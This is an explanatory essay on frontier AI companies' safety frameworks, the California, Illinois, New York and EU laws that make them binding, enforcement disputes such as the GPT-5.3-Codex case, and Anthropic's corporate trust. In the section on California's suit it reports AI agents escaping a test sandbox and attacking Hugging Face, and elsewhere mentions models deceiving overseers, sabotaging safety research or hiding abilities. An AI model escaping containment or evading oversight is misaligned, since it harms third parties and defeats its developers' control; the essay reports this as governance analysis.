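# Publishing the Binding AI Governance Documents of AI Companies, Their Red Lines and Their Past Versions

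## What these documents are and how they came to be published

Companies that build the most capable ("frontier") AI models write documents about how they will handle the dangers of those models. The central one is the safety framework, a standing document on how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risks from its frontier models. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework. A typical framework lists the risks the company tests for, the limits it has set itself and the people who decide what happens when a model gets near one. Companies began to publish frameworks voluntarily in 2023, and California and the European Union have since made rules that give some of them legal force. Whether the rules in these documents are good is a separate question from how much of the material, including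 replaced versions, a company should publish.

### The parts of a commitment

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability. A model reaches this level if, with tools but no human help, it can find and build working "zero-day" exploits (attacks on flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about) in many well-defended critical systems. It also reaches this level if, given only a high-level goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target.

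That description is the capability threshold. The test is a set of capability evaluations designed to bring out everything a model can do. OpenAI runs them during development and again before release. The safeguard is a duty to "halt further development" until OpenAI has specified protections that would meet a Critical standard. At the next level down, High, OpenAI requires protections before release and security controls during development, but no halt. The decision-makers all belong to OpenAI. A group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

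The company had to apply the passage in the summer of 2026. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had Critical cyber capabilities. It paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements and said it would slow development until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold, making it the first model the company had placed at that level. Two days later it released GPT-6 Astra with stronger protections, which it described in a *Safety overview* (2026).

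Whether slowing down satisfied OpenAI's duty to halt depends on the framework's exact wording. Read literally, the duty to halt ends once OpenAI has written down what adequate protections would be, while a different passage requires protections to be working during development. Anyone checking OpenAI's conduct therefore needs the text that was in force that August. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that on 18 August, between the first warning and the release, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework.

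Other companies' frameworks have roughly the same anatomy. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, keeps a catalogue of what they have in common. Its first edition, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By the March 2025 edition there were twelve to compare, and the December 2025 edition covers the same twelve companies with several frameworks updated. METR looks for nine elements:

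| Element | What METR looks for | Frameworks with it, March 2025 | Frameworks with it, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Levels of ability that would pose severe risk and call for new protections | 9 | 9 |
| Model weight security | Measures against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model | 11 | 11 |
| Deployment mitigations | Measures against misuse of a model in service | 11 | 12 |
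| Conditions for halting deployment | When the company will not release a model, or will withdraw it | 8 | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | When the company will stop building a model | 7 | 8 |
| Full capability elicitation | Testing that does not underestimate the model | 7 | 7 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | When and how often the company tests | 9 | 9 |
| Accountability | Internal and external oversight of the framework | 10 | 12 |
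| Updating | How the company will revise the framework | 12 | 12 |

A provision for changing the document is the only element that all twelve companies had from the start. In December 2025, four frameworks (Naver's, Cohere's, Amazon's and xAI's) lacked conditions for stopping development, probably the most expensive promise on the list.

METR's table records whether an element is present, not how strict it is. The companies' labels don't show strictness either, because companies can define the same label differently. Microsoft and OpenAI both use High and Critical for biological and chemical dangers. Microsoft rates a model Critical if it significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person to develop and deliver a known weapon. OpenAI reserves Critical for models that help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that can complete the whole engineering process for a biological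 threat without a human. A model could plausibly be Critical under Microsoft's definition and only High under OpenAI's.

The counts are also becoming outdated. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) noted fuller frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, still judged that the frameworks "have weak teeth" because some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

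### From voluntary pledges to required publication

In July 2023, leading AI companies made eight promises to the US government, set out in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*. These included testing by internal and external teams who try to make a model misbehave, protection of unreleased model weights, and research on societal risks. The sixth was to publish a report for each significant new public release, with the model's safety evaluations and limitations. The companies intended the promises to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues. None of the eight promises committed a company to state in advance what test result would make it stop.

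METR proposed the "responsible scaling policy" in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one on 19 September. The British government then asked companies to publish their safety policies before the summit it was hosting at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, and issued a guide to accompany the request. *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) describes companies setting risk thresholds in advance, committing to specific protections at each one and preparing to pause if those protections are not ready. It says a threshold should be specific enough that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met it. It adds that companies might publish their thresholds for outsiders to scrutinise, since the risks fall on society as well as on the company. The government said it was not mandating any of this. OpenAI published a first, "beta" version of its framework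 on 18 December, according to the copy in the policy archive AGORA (OpenAI, 2023).

Only a few companies had published safety frameworks before the AI summit in Seoul. On 21 May 2024 sixteen companies agreed there to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which the British and South Korean governments announced. Each company promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company adequately reduced it, explain how the company had chosen them, and say what it would do if a model met them. If no protection could bring the risk back below the threshold, the companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

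In the Seoul text, companies also promised to be publicly transparent about how they carried out the commitments, with a wide exception for details that would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information out of proportion to the benefit to society. They should still share those details with trusted parties such as their home governments. If a company changed its approach, it would say so publicly and give its reasons.

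Four more companies (Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI) signed just before the Paris summit, according to the regulatory news service MLex (2025), bringing the total to twenty. Twelve of them had published a framework by March 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. Of the other eight, IBM had summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung had published a framework for on-device AI. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list compiled while xAI's framework was still a draft, shows nothing published by the remaining six: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The Seoul text contains no penalty for missing the deadline. In December 2025, METR still counted twelve companies with published frameworks.

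The voluntary phase led most of the large American developers to publish, but had much less effect elsewhere. At the start of 2026, the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) still described most risk management in the industry as voluntary, with a few jurisdictions beginning to turn some practices into legal requirements. The two most relevant here are California, where the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required large developers to publish a framework since 1 January 2026, and the EU, which has a Code of Practice for providers of general-purpose AI models.

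*Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis of US state bills through June 2026 by the Washington policy institute CSIS, found that the most demanding proposals had failed while more modest ones that mirror industry practice had become law. So to a fair degree, lawmakers were requiring a document that some companies already wrote.

Companies have fitted their older documents to the new duty in different ways. On 28 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices line up with the Californian and European requirements. It kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation, including internal practices that go beyond the legal requirements. Anthropic (2026) still called its Responsible Scaling Policy a "voluntary framework" when it announced version 3.0 in February 2026. A company can therefore have two public documents on catastrophic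 risk, and readers have to find out which of them outsiders can enforce.

### Other documents that look similar

AI companies write several kinds of document besides safety frameworks. A company publishes a system card with a particular model to report the model's test results and the protections in place at release. A risk report assesses danger more broadly at a given date. Anthropic's risk reports, introduced with version 3.0 of its safety framework, are meant to quantify risk across all the models it has deployed. A usage policy lists what customers may not do with a model. A document on model behaviour, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution, describes how the company wants its models to act, including which requests they should refuse. A customer contract sets out what the company and a particular customer owe each other. A company charter is the corporation's founding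 legal document and defines its purpose and the powers of its directors and shareholders.

System cards and risk reports describe a single point in time, whereas frameworks, usage policies, behaviour documents, contracts and charters set rules that hold until someone changes them. These rules apply to different parties. For example, a usage policy mainly restricts the customer, while a safety framework is supposed to restrict the company.

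The sorting is imperfect because companies sometimes make a lasting promise when they release a model. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model clearly more capable than that one. This commitment led to the report on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. But the version history that Anthropic (2026) keeps on its website shows no new version of the Responsible Scaling Policy between May 2025 and 24 February 2026, so someone who read only the policy would not have known about the promise.

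### Rules, limits and earlier versions

A company can easily publish its current rules, the limits within them, or the earlier versions of both without publishing the others. People who call for "publishing the safety policy" often mean all three.

Cohere, which sells AI models to businesses, has a framework that sets rules but no limits. METR found four of the nine elements it looks for: weight security, deployment mitigations, accountability and a procedure for updates. It found no capability thresholds and no conditions for halting anything. There can be good reasons for that. Cohere wrote its framework around risks to its business customers, and a company that thinks its models are nowhere near catastrophic abilities may see little point in defining them. Other companies set thresholds but keep them loose on purpose. Microsoft uses qualitative thresholds and defends them as more flexible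 while the science of measuring risk is young. Companies may also avoid precise limits because these can force them to hold back work. OpenAI had set such a limit, and in August 2026 it had to hold back work on its most advanced model.

A company can leave out the history of its published limits without deciding to, just by replacing the old file with the new one. The Seoul commitments would not prevent this, since they call for companies to announce and explain changes but not to keep the old text available. A company may want readers to consult the rules now in force. It may also prefer not to make a dropped promise easy to look up, and the two motives are hard to tell apart from the outside. Outsiders can fill part of the gap by saving copies, but only of what the company made public. METR's index of *Published company policies* holds every numbered version of Anthropic's policy from 1.0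 onward, though Anthropic also keeps its own list.

The reverse case is possible too: a company could keep a flawless archive of documents that never contained a firm limit.

Two similar terms make these cases harder to discuss. A "red line" is a limit, stated together with what the company must or must not do on reaching it. A "redline" is lawyers' jargon for a document that marks every textual difference between two versions. Anthropic uses the second sense on its website, where the entry for the May 2026 revision reads "Version 3.3 and redline". The link leads to a marked-up comparison with the previous text, not a list of things Anthropic will never do. A company with no red lines could fully meet a demand to "publish their redlines" by releasing such comparisons. The term "marked-up comparison" is longer but hard to misunderstand.

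## When a company's policy binds the company

A safety framework or other document binds a company only if someone other than its authors can enforce it. To judge this, it helps to ask who can act when the company breaks the document, on what legal ground, and what the company then stands to lose. Whether the document says "will" and "must" or only "aims to" matters less than it seems to. A company can write "must" in a document that nobody outside the company can enforce, and a prosecutor can take the same company to court over a reassuring sentence in a blog post.

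### Who can enforce what

Plain public statements, such as the promises companies made to the White House in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024, bind a company least. A company that breaks one may get bad press or lose staff, but normally nobody can sue over the broken promise itself.

An internal rule with the board's approval has a little more force. Managers can discipline an employee who ignores it, and directors can demand an explanation from executives who do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has this kind of backing, since a board committee oversees the decisions that executives make under it. But the people who apply such a rule can usually rewrite it too, so it constrains employees without preventing the company from changing course. Shareholders or a trust may be able to hold directors to a stricter standard, depending on the company's charter.

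A public statement can also acquire legal force if it misleads people. US state laws against deceptive business practices apply to AI companies, though most were written for ordinary trade. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana filed separate suits against OpenAI under such laws, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). They accuse the company of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety and failing to disclose known risks, and they want penalties, damages and court orders requiring changes to the product. Some also want to restrict work on self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that they are aligned with human values.

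These laws prohibit companies from misleading people. They don't require a company to have a safety policy, or to keep following one it has openly withdrawn, so a careful company can reduce its legal risk by promising less. But calling a policy "voluntary" is a weak defence, because a voluntary promise can mislead people as easily as a compulsory one.

Regulators sometimes obtain binding commitments from a company. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) relays Politico's reporting that OpenAI accepted a binding agreement with security commitments when Bonta cleared its corporate restructuring in 2025. The commitments included an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. An agreement like this is between one company and one official, on terms the two negotiated.

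The strongest grade is a statute that requires a company to follow its own framework. California has had one since 1 January 2026.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 requires only "large frontier developers" to have a framework. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a "frontier model". That is a broadly capable model whose training takes more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

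AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the law's requirement that a large frontier developer "shall write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for its frontier models. The requirement to comply is unusual. California's legislators let each company write its own safety rules but made those rules enforceable against the company.

The framework must cover ten topics. Three come close to being red lines: the thresholds the company uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the protections it applies as a result, and its review of both before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house. The other seven are the security of model weights, the use of outside assessors, responses to incidents, internal governance, national and international standards, updates to the framework, and risks from the company's own use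 of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

Under the act, "catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A framework about bias or privacy would therefore be outside the act.

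SB 53 requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each topic, which is a low bar. The law sets no capability threshold of its own, and no test result automatically requires a company to stop. Because a loose framework is easier to comply with than a strict one, the duty to comply also gives a company's lawyers a reason to loosen the text. The company can amend its framework whenever it likes, without anyone's permission, as long as it publishes any material change with a justification within 30 days. An inconvenient rule therefore creates legal risk mainly if the company breaks it before changing it.

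The act separately bans frontier developers of any size from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers also may not mislead people about whether they are implementing and complying with their frameworks. The ban exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. The act gives no such defence to a company that breaks its own framework because it honestly misread it.

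SB 53 gives outsiders some of the evidence they need about what the company did. When a large frontier developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of any outside evaluators and the other steps it took under the framework. Readers can compare the report with the framework and look for gaps. For models it uses internally, the company sends summaries of its risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months, and the public has no right to see them.

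The penalties apply only to large frontier developers. Such a company faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it does any of the following:

- fails to publish or submit a document that the act requires
- makes a false or misleading statement that the act prohibits
- fails to report a critical safety incident
- fails to comply with its own framework

Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. A customer, competitor or watchdog group that spots a breach can report it to the attorney general's office and to journalists. A smaller frontier developer must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk, but it faces no penalty under this act if it does.

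Employees are better placed than other people outside the decision to act on a breach. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. A worker who suffers retaliation can sue, and a court can award attorney's fees. These protections matter because many breaches of a framework would be invisible from outside the company. If a company promises to run a test in a certain way and then cuts it short, the staff who ran it are the most likely to know.

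The maximum penalty for a single violation is small for companies of this size, at 0.2% of the revenue threshold above which the framework duty applies. The act does not define how to count violations, so a breach that lasts for months might be one violation or many. Unless a court finds many violations, a large company would probably worry less about the fine than about the embarrassment of a public case and the documents disclosed in it.

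*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes the act as trusting companies to choose their own risk practices while government bodies verify their claims. The report still listed basic choices for California to make in November 2026, including how detailed frameworks should be. The act provides less clearly for verification than for trust. It gives the state incident reports, summaries and protected informants, but no routine right to go into a company and check.

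### New York, Illinois and the European Union

Illinois became the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier developers when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains. Large developers must have an independent third party audit their compliance every year. The framework looks much like California's. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) lists its contents, which include thresholds, mitigations, security for unreleased weights and the practices that ensure the company implements the document.

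In California, the attorney general depends on a tip, an incident or a discrepancy in something the company published to notice a breach. In Illinois, an auditor will check for breaches each year, though how much the auditor finds will depend on access and on how precise the framework is. An auditor can't do much with a promise to take "appropriate" measures. The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois law to federal securities regulation because it requires disclosure and leaves the public to judge. That comparison is fair for the content of frameworks, but it understates the role of the audit, which makes someone other than the public responsible for checking.

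None of these requirements is in force yet. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with its whistleblower rules and a duty to disclose information to the state. The framework and audit duties follow on 1 January 2028.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to KPMG, and requires large developers to publish a safety framework. Legislators have since overhauled the text, so descriptions of the original bill can mislead. CSIS found two notable differences from California's law. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California normally allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York also lacks the whistleblower protections that most comparable regimes have. The act creates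 an office to oversee developers. Dunne (2026) sees the state laws as an apparently coordinated set in which California contributes transparency, New York an overseer and Illinois the audit. When New York's governor signed the act in December 2025, her office announced penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Following the voluntary Code of Practice is one way for a provider of general-purpose AI models to show that it complies with the EU AI Act. A provider that signs the Code's safety and security chapter agrees to write a framework, implement it and give it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The provider has to publish only a summary of the framework, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. California, by contrast, requires companies to publish the full document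 on a website, subject to redactions.

The EU's potential penalties are far larger. As adopted in 2024, the AI Act allows the Commission to fine these providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, from 2 August 2026. For a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, 3% would be $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The fine is for breaking the Act, and the Code is a way to show compliance with it. A provider that never signed the Code must still comply with the Act and show its compliance some other way.

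### Whether federal law overrides the states

SB 53 doesn't apply to the extent that federal law preempts it, meaning that Congress has displaced state rules on the same subject. It also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal government entity. Congress hasn't enacted a national framework or generally displaced the three state laws. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) described the country in July as lacking a federal approach, while states had introduced nearly 1,200 AI bills and enacted 150. Four months later, Ziosi and colleagues still treated California's law as an experiment that federal policymakers could learn from.

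President Trump has tried to limit state AI regulation through an executive order. UC Davis Graduate School of Management's *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle* attributes the order to a fear that 50 different regimes would thwart innovation and burden start-ups in particular. But an executive order does not by itself repeal a state statute, and the administration would need Congress or the courts for that.

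A bill could change the position. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have drafted a bipartisan Great American AI Act (Khan, 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). The draft would require large frontier developers to publish a framework, review it every year and publish material changes within 30 days, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. OpenAI has pushed in a similar direction with a blueprint, published on 2 June 2026, for what it called "reverse federalism", in which Congress would turn recent and pending state laws into federal ones (Khan, 2026).

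Whether a federal replacement for SB 53 would bind companies to their published policies depends on whether it requires them to "comply with" those policies. If it required only publication, readers would have much the same documents, but California's attorney general would lose the power to fine a company for ignoring them. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services accept an equivalent federal regime in place of California's, but only for incident reporting.

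### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public argument over the duty to comply came about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the model was the first to reach the High level for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework. The framework requires special safeguards for models with high cyber risk, to guard against a model misbehaving on its own by deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its true abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

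The Midas Project read the clause as requiring the safeguards for any model rated High in cybersecurity, while OpenAI read it as requiring them only if the model also has long-range autonomy, meaning that it can work on its own for long stretches. OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified what it meant in the safety report released with the model.

OpenAI's reading makes some sense as policy, because a model that is good at hacking but can't pursue a plan for long is less likely to do serious damage on its own initiative. But the reading only helps OpenAI if GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI said the model had not demonstrated it, relying on proxy tests and the judgment of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced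 OpenAI model already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. That doesn't prove GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, but it makes it harder to rule this out confidently on proxy evidence.

The timing is harder to defend. OpenAI could have amended the clause before the release, and SB 53 would have allowed it to do so without anyone's approval. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, made this complaint and added that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. OpenAI instead clarified the clause in the model's own safety report, when the stricter meaning would have been a burden. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law only requires a company to follow a plan that it chooses itself and can change as needed, and not to lie about it.

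If the attorney general brought such a case, a court would have to decide what the clause meant, and SB 53 has no rule for reading an ambiguous framework. The court might give weight to what the company says it intended, or it might hold the company to what an ordinary reader would have understood. The second approach seems better suited to a law about public commitments, since readers can't know an intention the company hasn't published. If OpenAI sincerely believed its own reading, that would help it more against a charge of misleading the public about its compliance than against a charge of breaking the framework.

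The allegation led to no public finding at the time. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with SB 53. The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not comment on investigations, even to confirm or deny that one existed.

### California's suit against OpenAI

Bonta did sue OpenAI nine months later, over a different event. In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a closed testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been measuring how well the models could hack and had switched off the safety filters that normally block hacking. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the filing describes about 700 agents and an intrusion of roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face said the intruders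 had accessed five customer datasets.

SB 53 does not appear to be part of the case. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites a section of the Civil Code on public nuisances and the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta's introduction does not mention SB 53. *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), a summary on the forum LessWrong, describes the grounds in more detail and does not include SB 53 among them. According to the summary, the unfair competition claim rests on creating a public nuisance, on deceptive statements and intrusions, and on developing highly capable models without adequate safeguards.

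OpenAI's published assurances are still central. Bonta alleges that the company repeatedly told users and the public that it had appropriate safeguards throughout development, including robust monitoring and secure test environments. He says these statements were misleading because OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. The attorney general is therefore using alleged breaches of internal policy as evidence that public statements were misleading. The introduction refers only to policies in general, without naming the Preparedness Framework.

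That allegation sounds close to a breach of SB 53, but Bonta's case rests on older law. One plausible reason is the remedies. SB 53 provides for a fine when a company breaks its framework, while Bonta wants court orders that would make OpenAI stop the practices and remove the danger, along with restitution and the surrender of profits. Fines under the Unfair Competition Law are $2,500 per violation for each defendant, compared with a maximum of $1 million per penalty under SB 53, so the orders are probably the more serious threat to OpenAI. SB 53 leaves other legal remedies intact, so Bonta can still use the older law.

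The act's definitions may also have been an obstacle. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that OpenAI had no duty to report the attack to the state, because the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes safety evaluations of this kind. That is mostly right, but a company must also report a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The exclusion covers evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning the deception. OpenAI's evaluation was meant to measure hacking, so it is debatable whether the exclusion applies. The prosecution would still have to show deception and the increase in risk.

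A claim that OpenAI broke its framework would require showing that it broke a particular clause, but would not depend on the definition of an incident. The Codex dispute gives some idea of how the company might respond. A claim of deception, by contrast, lets Bonta rely on all of OpenAI's public statements about its testing, taken together.

Bonta still needs to know what happened inside the company. His office served a subpoena on 30 September. He alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. According to Xinhua, he also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, while it had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents. If an attorney general with subpoena powers has this much trouble getting information, someone comparing a published framework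 with a system card is unlikely to learn more.

These are allegations, and OpenAI disputes the suit's portrayal of it. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit singles out OpenAI over a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack. Neither point settles whether OpenAI's earlier assurances were misleading when it made them, which a court would have to decide.

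### Anthropic's two frameworks

Both sides in the Codex dispute treated the same document as the relevant one but disagreed about what one of its clauses meant. With Anthropic, a reader first has to work out which document is relevant. The company calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and meets its duties under SB 53 through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. When it published the framework in December 2025, it said the older policy would continue to reflect its view of best practice, even where that went beyond the law or differed from it.

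On the straightforward reading, the compliance framework, which California's attorney general enforces, binds Anthropic, but the Responsible Scaling Policy does not. If Anthropic broke a promise that appears only in the Responsible Scaling Policy, the attorney general could not fine it for failing to comply with its compliance framework. SB 53 also would not require Anthropic to justify deleting that promise.

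This is probably correct, but the statute leaves room to argue otherwise. SB 53 defines a framework by its content, as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The Responsible Scaling Policy fits that description well. An attorney general could argue that a company can't put some of its protocols beyond the law's reach by publishing them under a different title. Anthropic could reply that the act requires "a" framework, that it has published one, and that legislators did not mean to punish companies for promising more than the minimum. That reply also has a practical basis, because companies would have a good reason to stop making extra promises if every one became enforceable.

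Even on the straightforward reading, the law applies to the Responsible Scaling Policy to some extent, because the ban on misleading statements covers anything Anthropic says, in any document, about how it manages catastrophic risk. If Anthropic told the public that it was following the policy while ignoring it, the attorney general could act on the false statement. Consumer-protection law might also cover this conduct. But the law does not make Anthropic keep the policy, or stop it from openly weakening a promise that appears nowhere else.

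Someone who reads only the Responsible Scaling Policy, the far better known of the two documents, would therefore miss the text a prosecutor would use and could misunderstand what Anthropic has committed to by law. Anthropic described the compliance framework as covering cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; the risks of sabotage and loss of control; and its handling of safety incidents. A reader who wants to know whether a particular promise is enforceable has to look for it in that framework. California's attorney general can enforce a promise that appears in both documents, but if it appears only in the Responsible Scaling Policy, the reader is relying mainly on Anthropic's own governance.

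Readers of OpenAI's policies have had a similar task since May 2026, when the company published its Frontier Governance Framework alongside the Preparedness Framework. In February, OpenAI defended GPT-5.3-Codex by arguing about what the Preparedness Framework meant. In a similar dispute today, it could first argue that the Preparedness Framework is not the document the law requires it to follow.

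## Charters, trusts and securities filings

If no AI statute covers a company's promise, whether the promise lasts depends on the people who run the company and on whoever can replace them. Corporate documents determine who those people are, and courts enforce these documents under ordinary company law. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both Delaware public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests.

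### Four kinds of corporate document

Under Delaware law and US securities rules, the main documents work roughly as follows:

| Document | What it fixes | Who can amend it | Who can sue over it | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate of incorporation (the charter) | The company's purpose, its classes of shares and their votes | The board proposes and shareholders vote; a class of shares usually votes separately on changes that would harm its rights | Shareholders | Anyone, by ordering a copy from the state |
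| Bylaws | How meetings, elections and committees work | Shareholders, and the board too if the charter allows it | Shareholders | Insiders, until the company lists its shares |
| Shareholder agreement | How certain shareholders will vote, sell shares or get information | Normally the people who signed it | The people who signed it | Insiders, unless a listed company has to file it as important to investors |
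| Trust agreement | Who the trustees are and what they may do with the trust's property | Whoever the agreement names | Trustees and anyone else with rights under the agreement or trust law | Insiders, with no general duty to file it |

Ordinary members of the public can't sue over any of these documents. Shareholders can sue over the directors' duty to weigh the public purpose, but only if together they hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Reuters, in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, put Anthropic's expected valuation at $1.5 trillion, 2% of which is $30 billion. Far more investors could therefore sue over this duty once Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026.

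Those investors would still find it hard to win. Directors satisfy the duty if they make an informed, disinterested decision that a person of sound judgment could approve. The court would review how the directors balanced competing interests, not whether the company kept a particular safety promise.

Delaware also requires a public benefit corporation to report to its shareholders on its public purpose at least every two years, but does not require it to publish the report. Anthropic plans to publish one every year, beginning with its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), which includes a commentary from the trust that elects most of the company's board.

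### Anthropic's trust before the filing

That trust is the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a 2023 post, describes it as an independent body of five people with no financial stake in the company. They can select and remove some of the directors, and their share grows over time to a majority. The trust has this power because it holds Class T stock, a special class created in Anthropic's charter.

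Outsiders could read Anthropic's charter, though not conveniently. Zach Stein-Perlman obtained successive versions from the State of Delaware and posted them online, and Willison (2026) compared their wording. In 2021 the company's stated purpose was to develop AI for humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement". Every later version up to 2024 has "the long term benefit of humanity" instead. Outsiders can therefore trace a charter's changes even if the company doesn't publish them, provided somebody orders every version and posts it.

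Outsiders could not do this with the trust agreement. They knew about it from descriptions, including *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an article on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance by people who had helped design the trust. It explained that a supermajority of stockholders could change the arrangement as a "failsafe" against the trustees, and that the required supermajority would grow over time. It did not specify the size of the supermajority.

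The main criticism started from that gap. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, under terms that outsiders could not check. If a few large investors could together reach the threshold for changing it, the trust would control the board only while those investors approved of its actions. The post also noted that the company and some groups of long-standing stockholders could enforce the trust agreement, though its author was unsure what this meant. This is an odd arrangement for a body meant to resist commercial pressure, since the trustees might have to resist the same people who can hold them to their duties.

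According to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a LessWrong post about an earlier version of the charter, Class T stock would last until the trust itself chose to convert it, and Anthropic could not take away the trust's powers until then. The company also had to give the trust five days' notice before a sale or transfer of stock with half or more of the votes. The charter was complete and accurate in itself, but someone who read only the charter might reasonably have concluded that investors could not override the trust at all, because the failsafe that allowed this was in the unpublished agreement.

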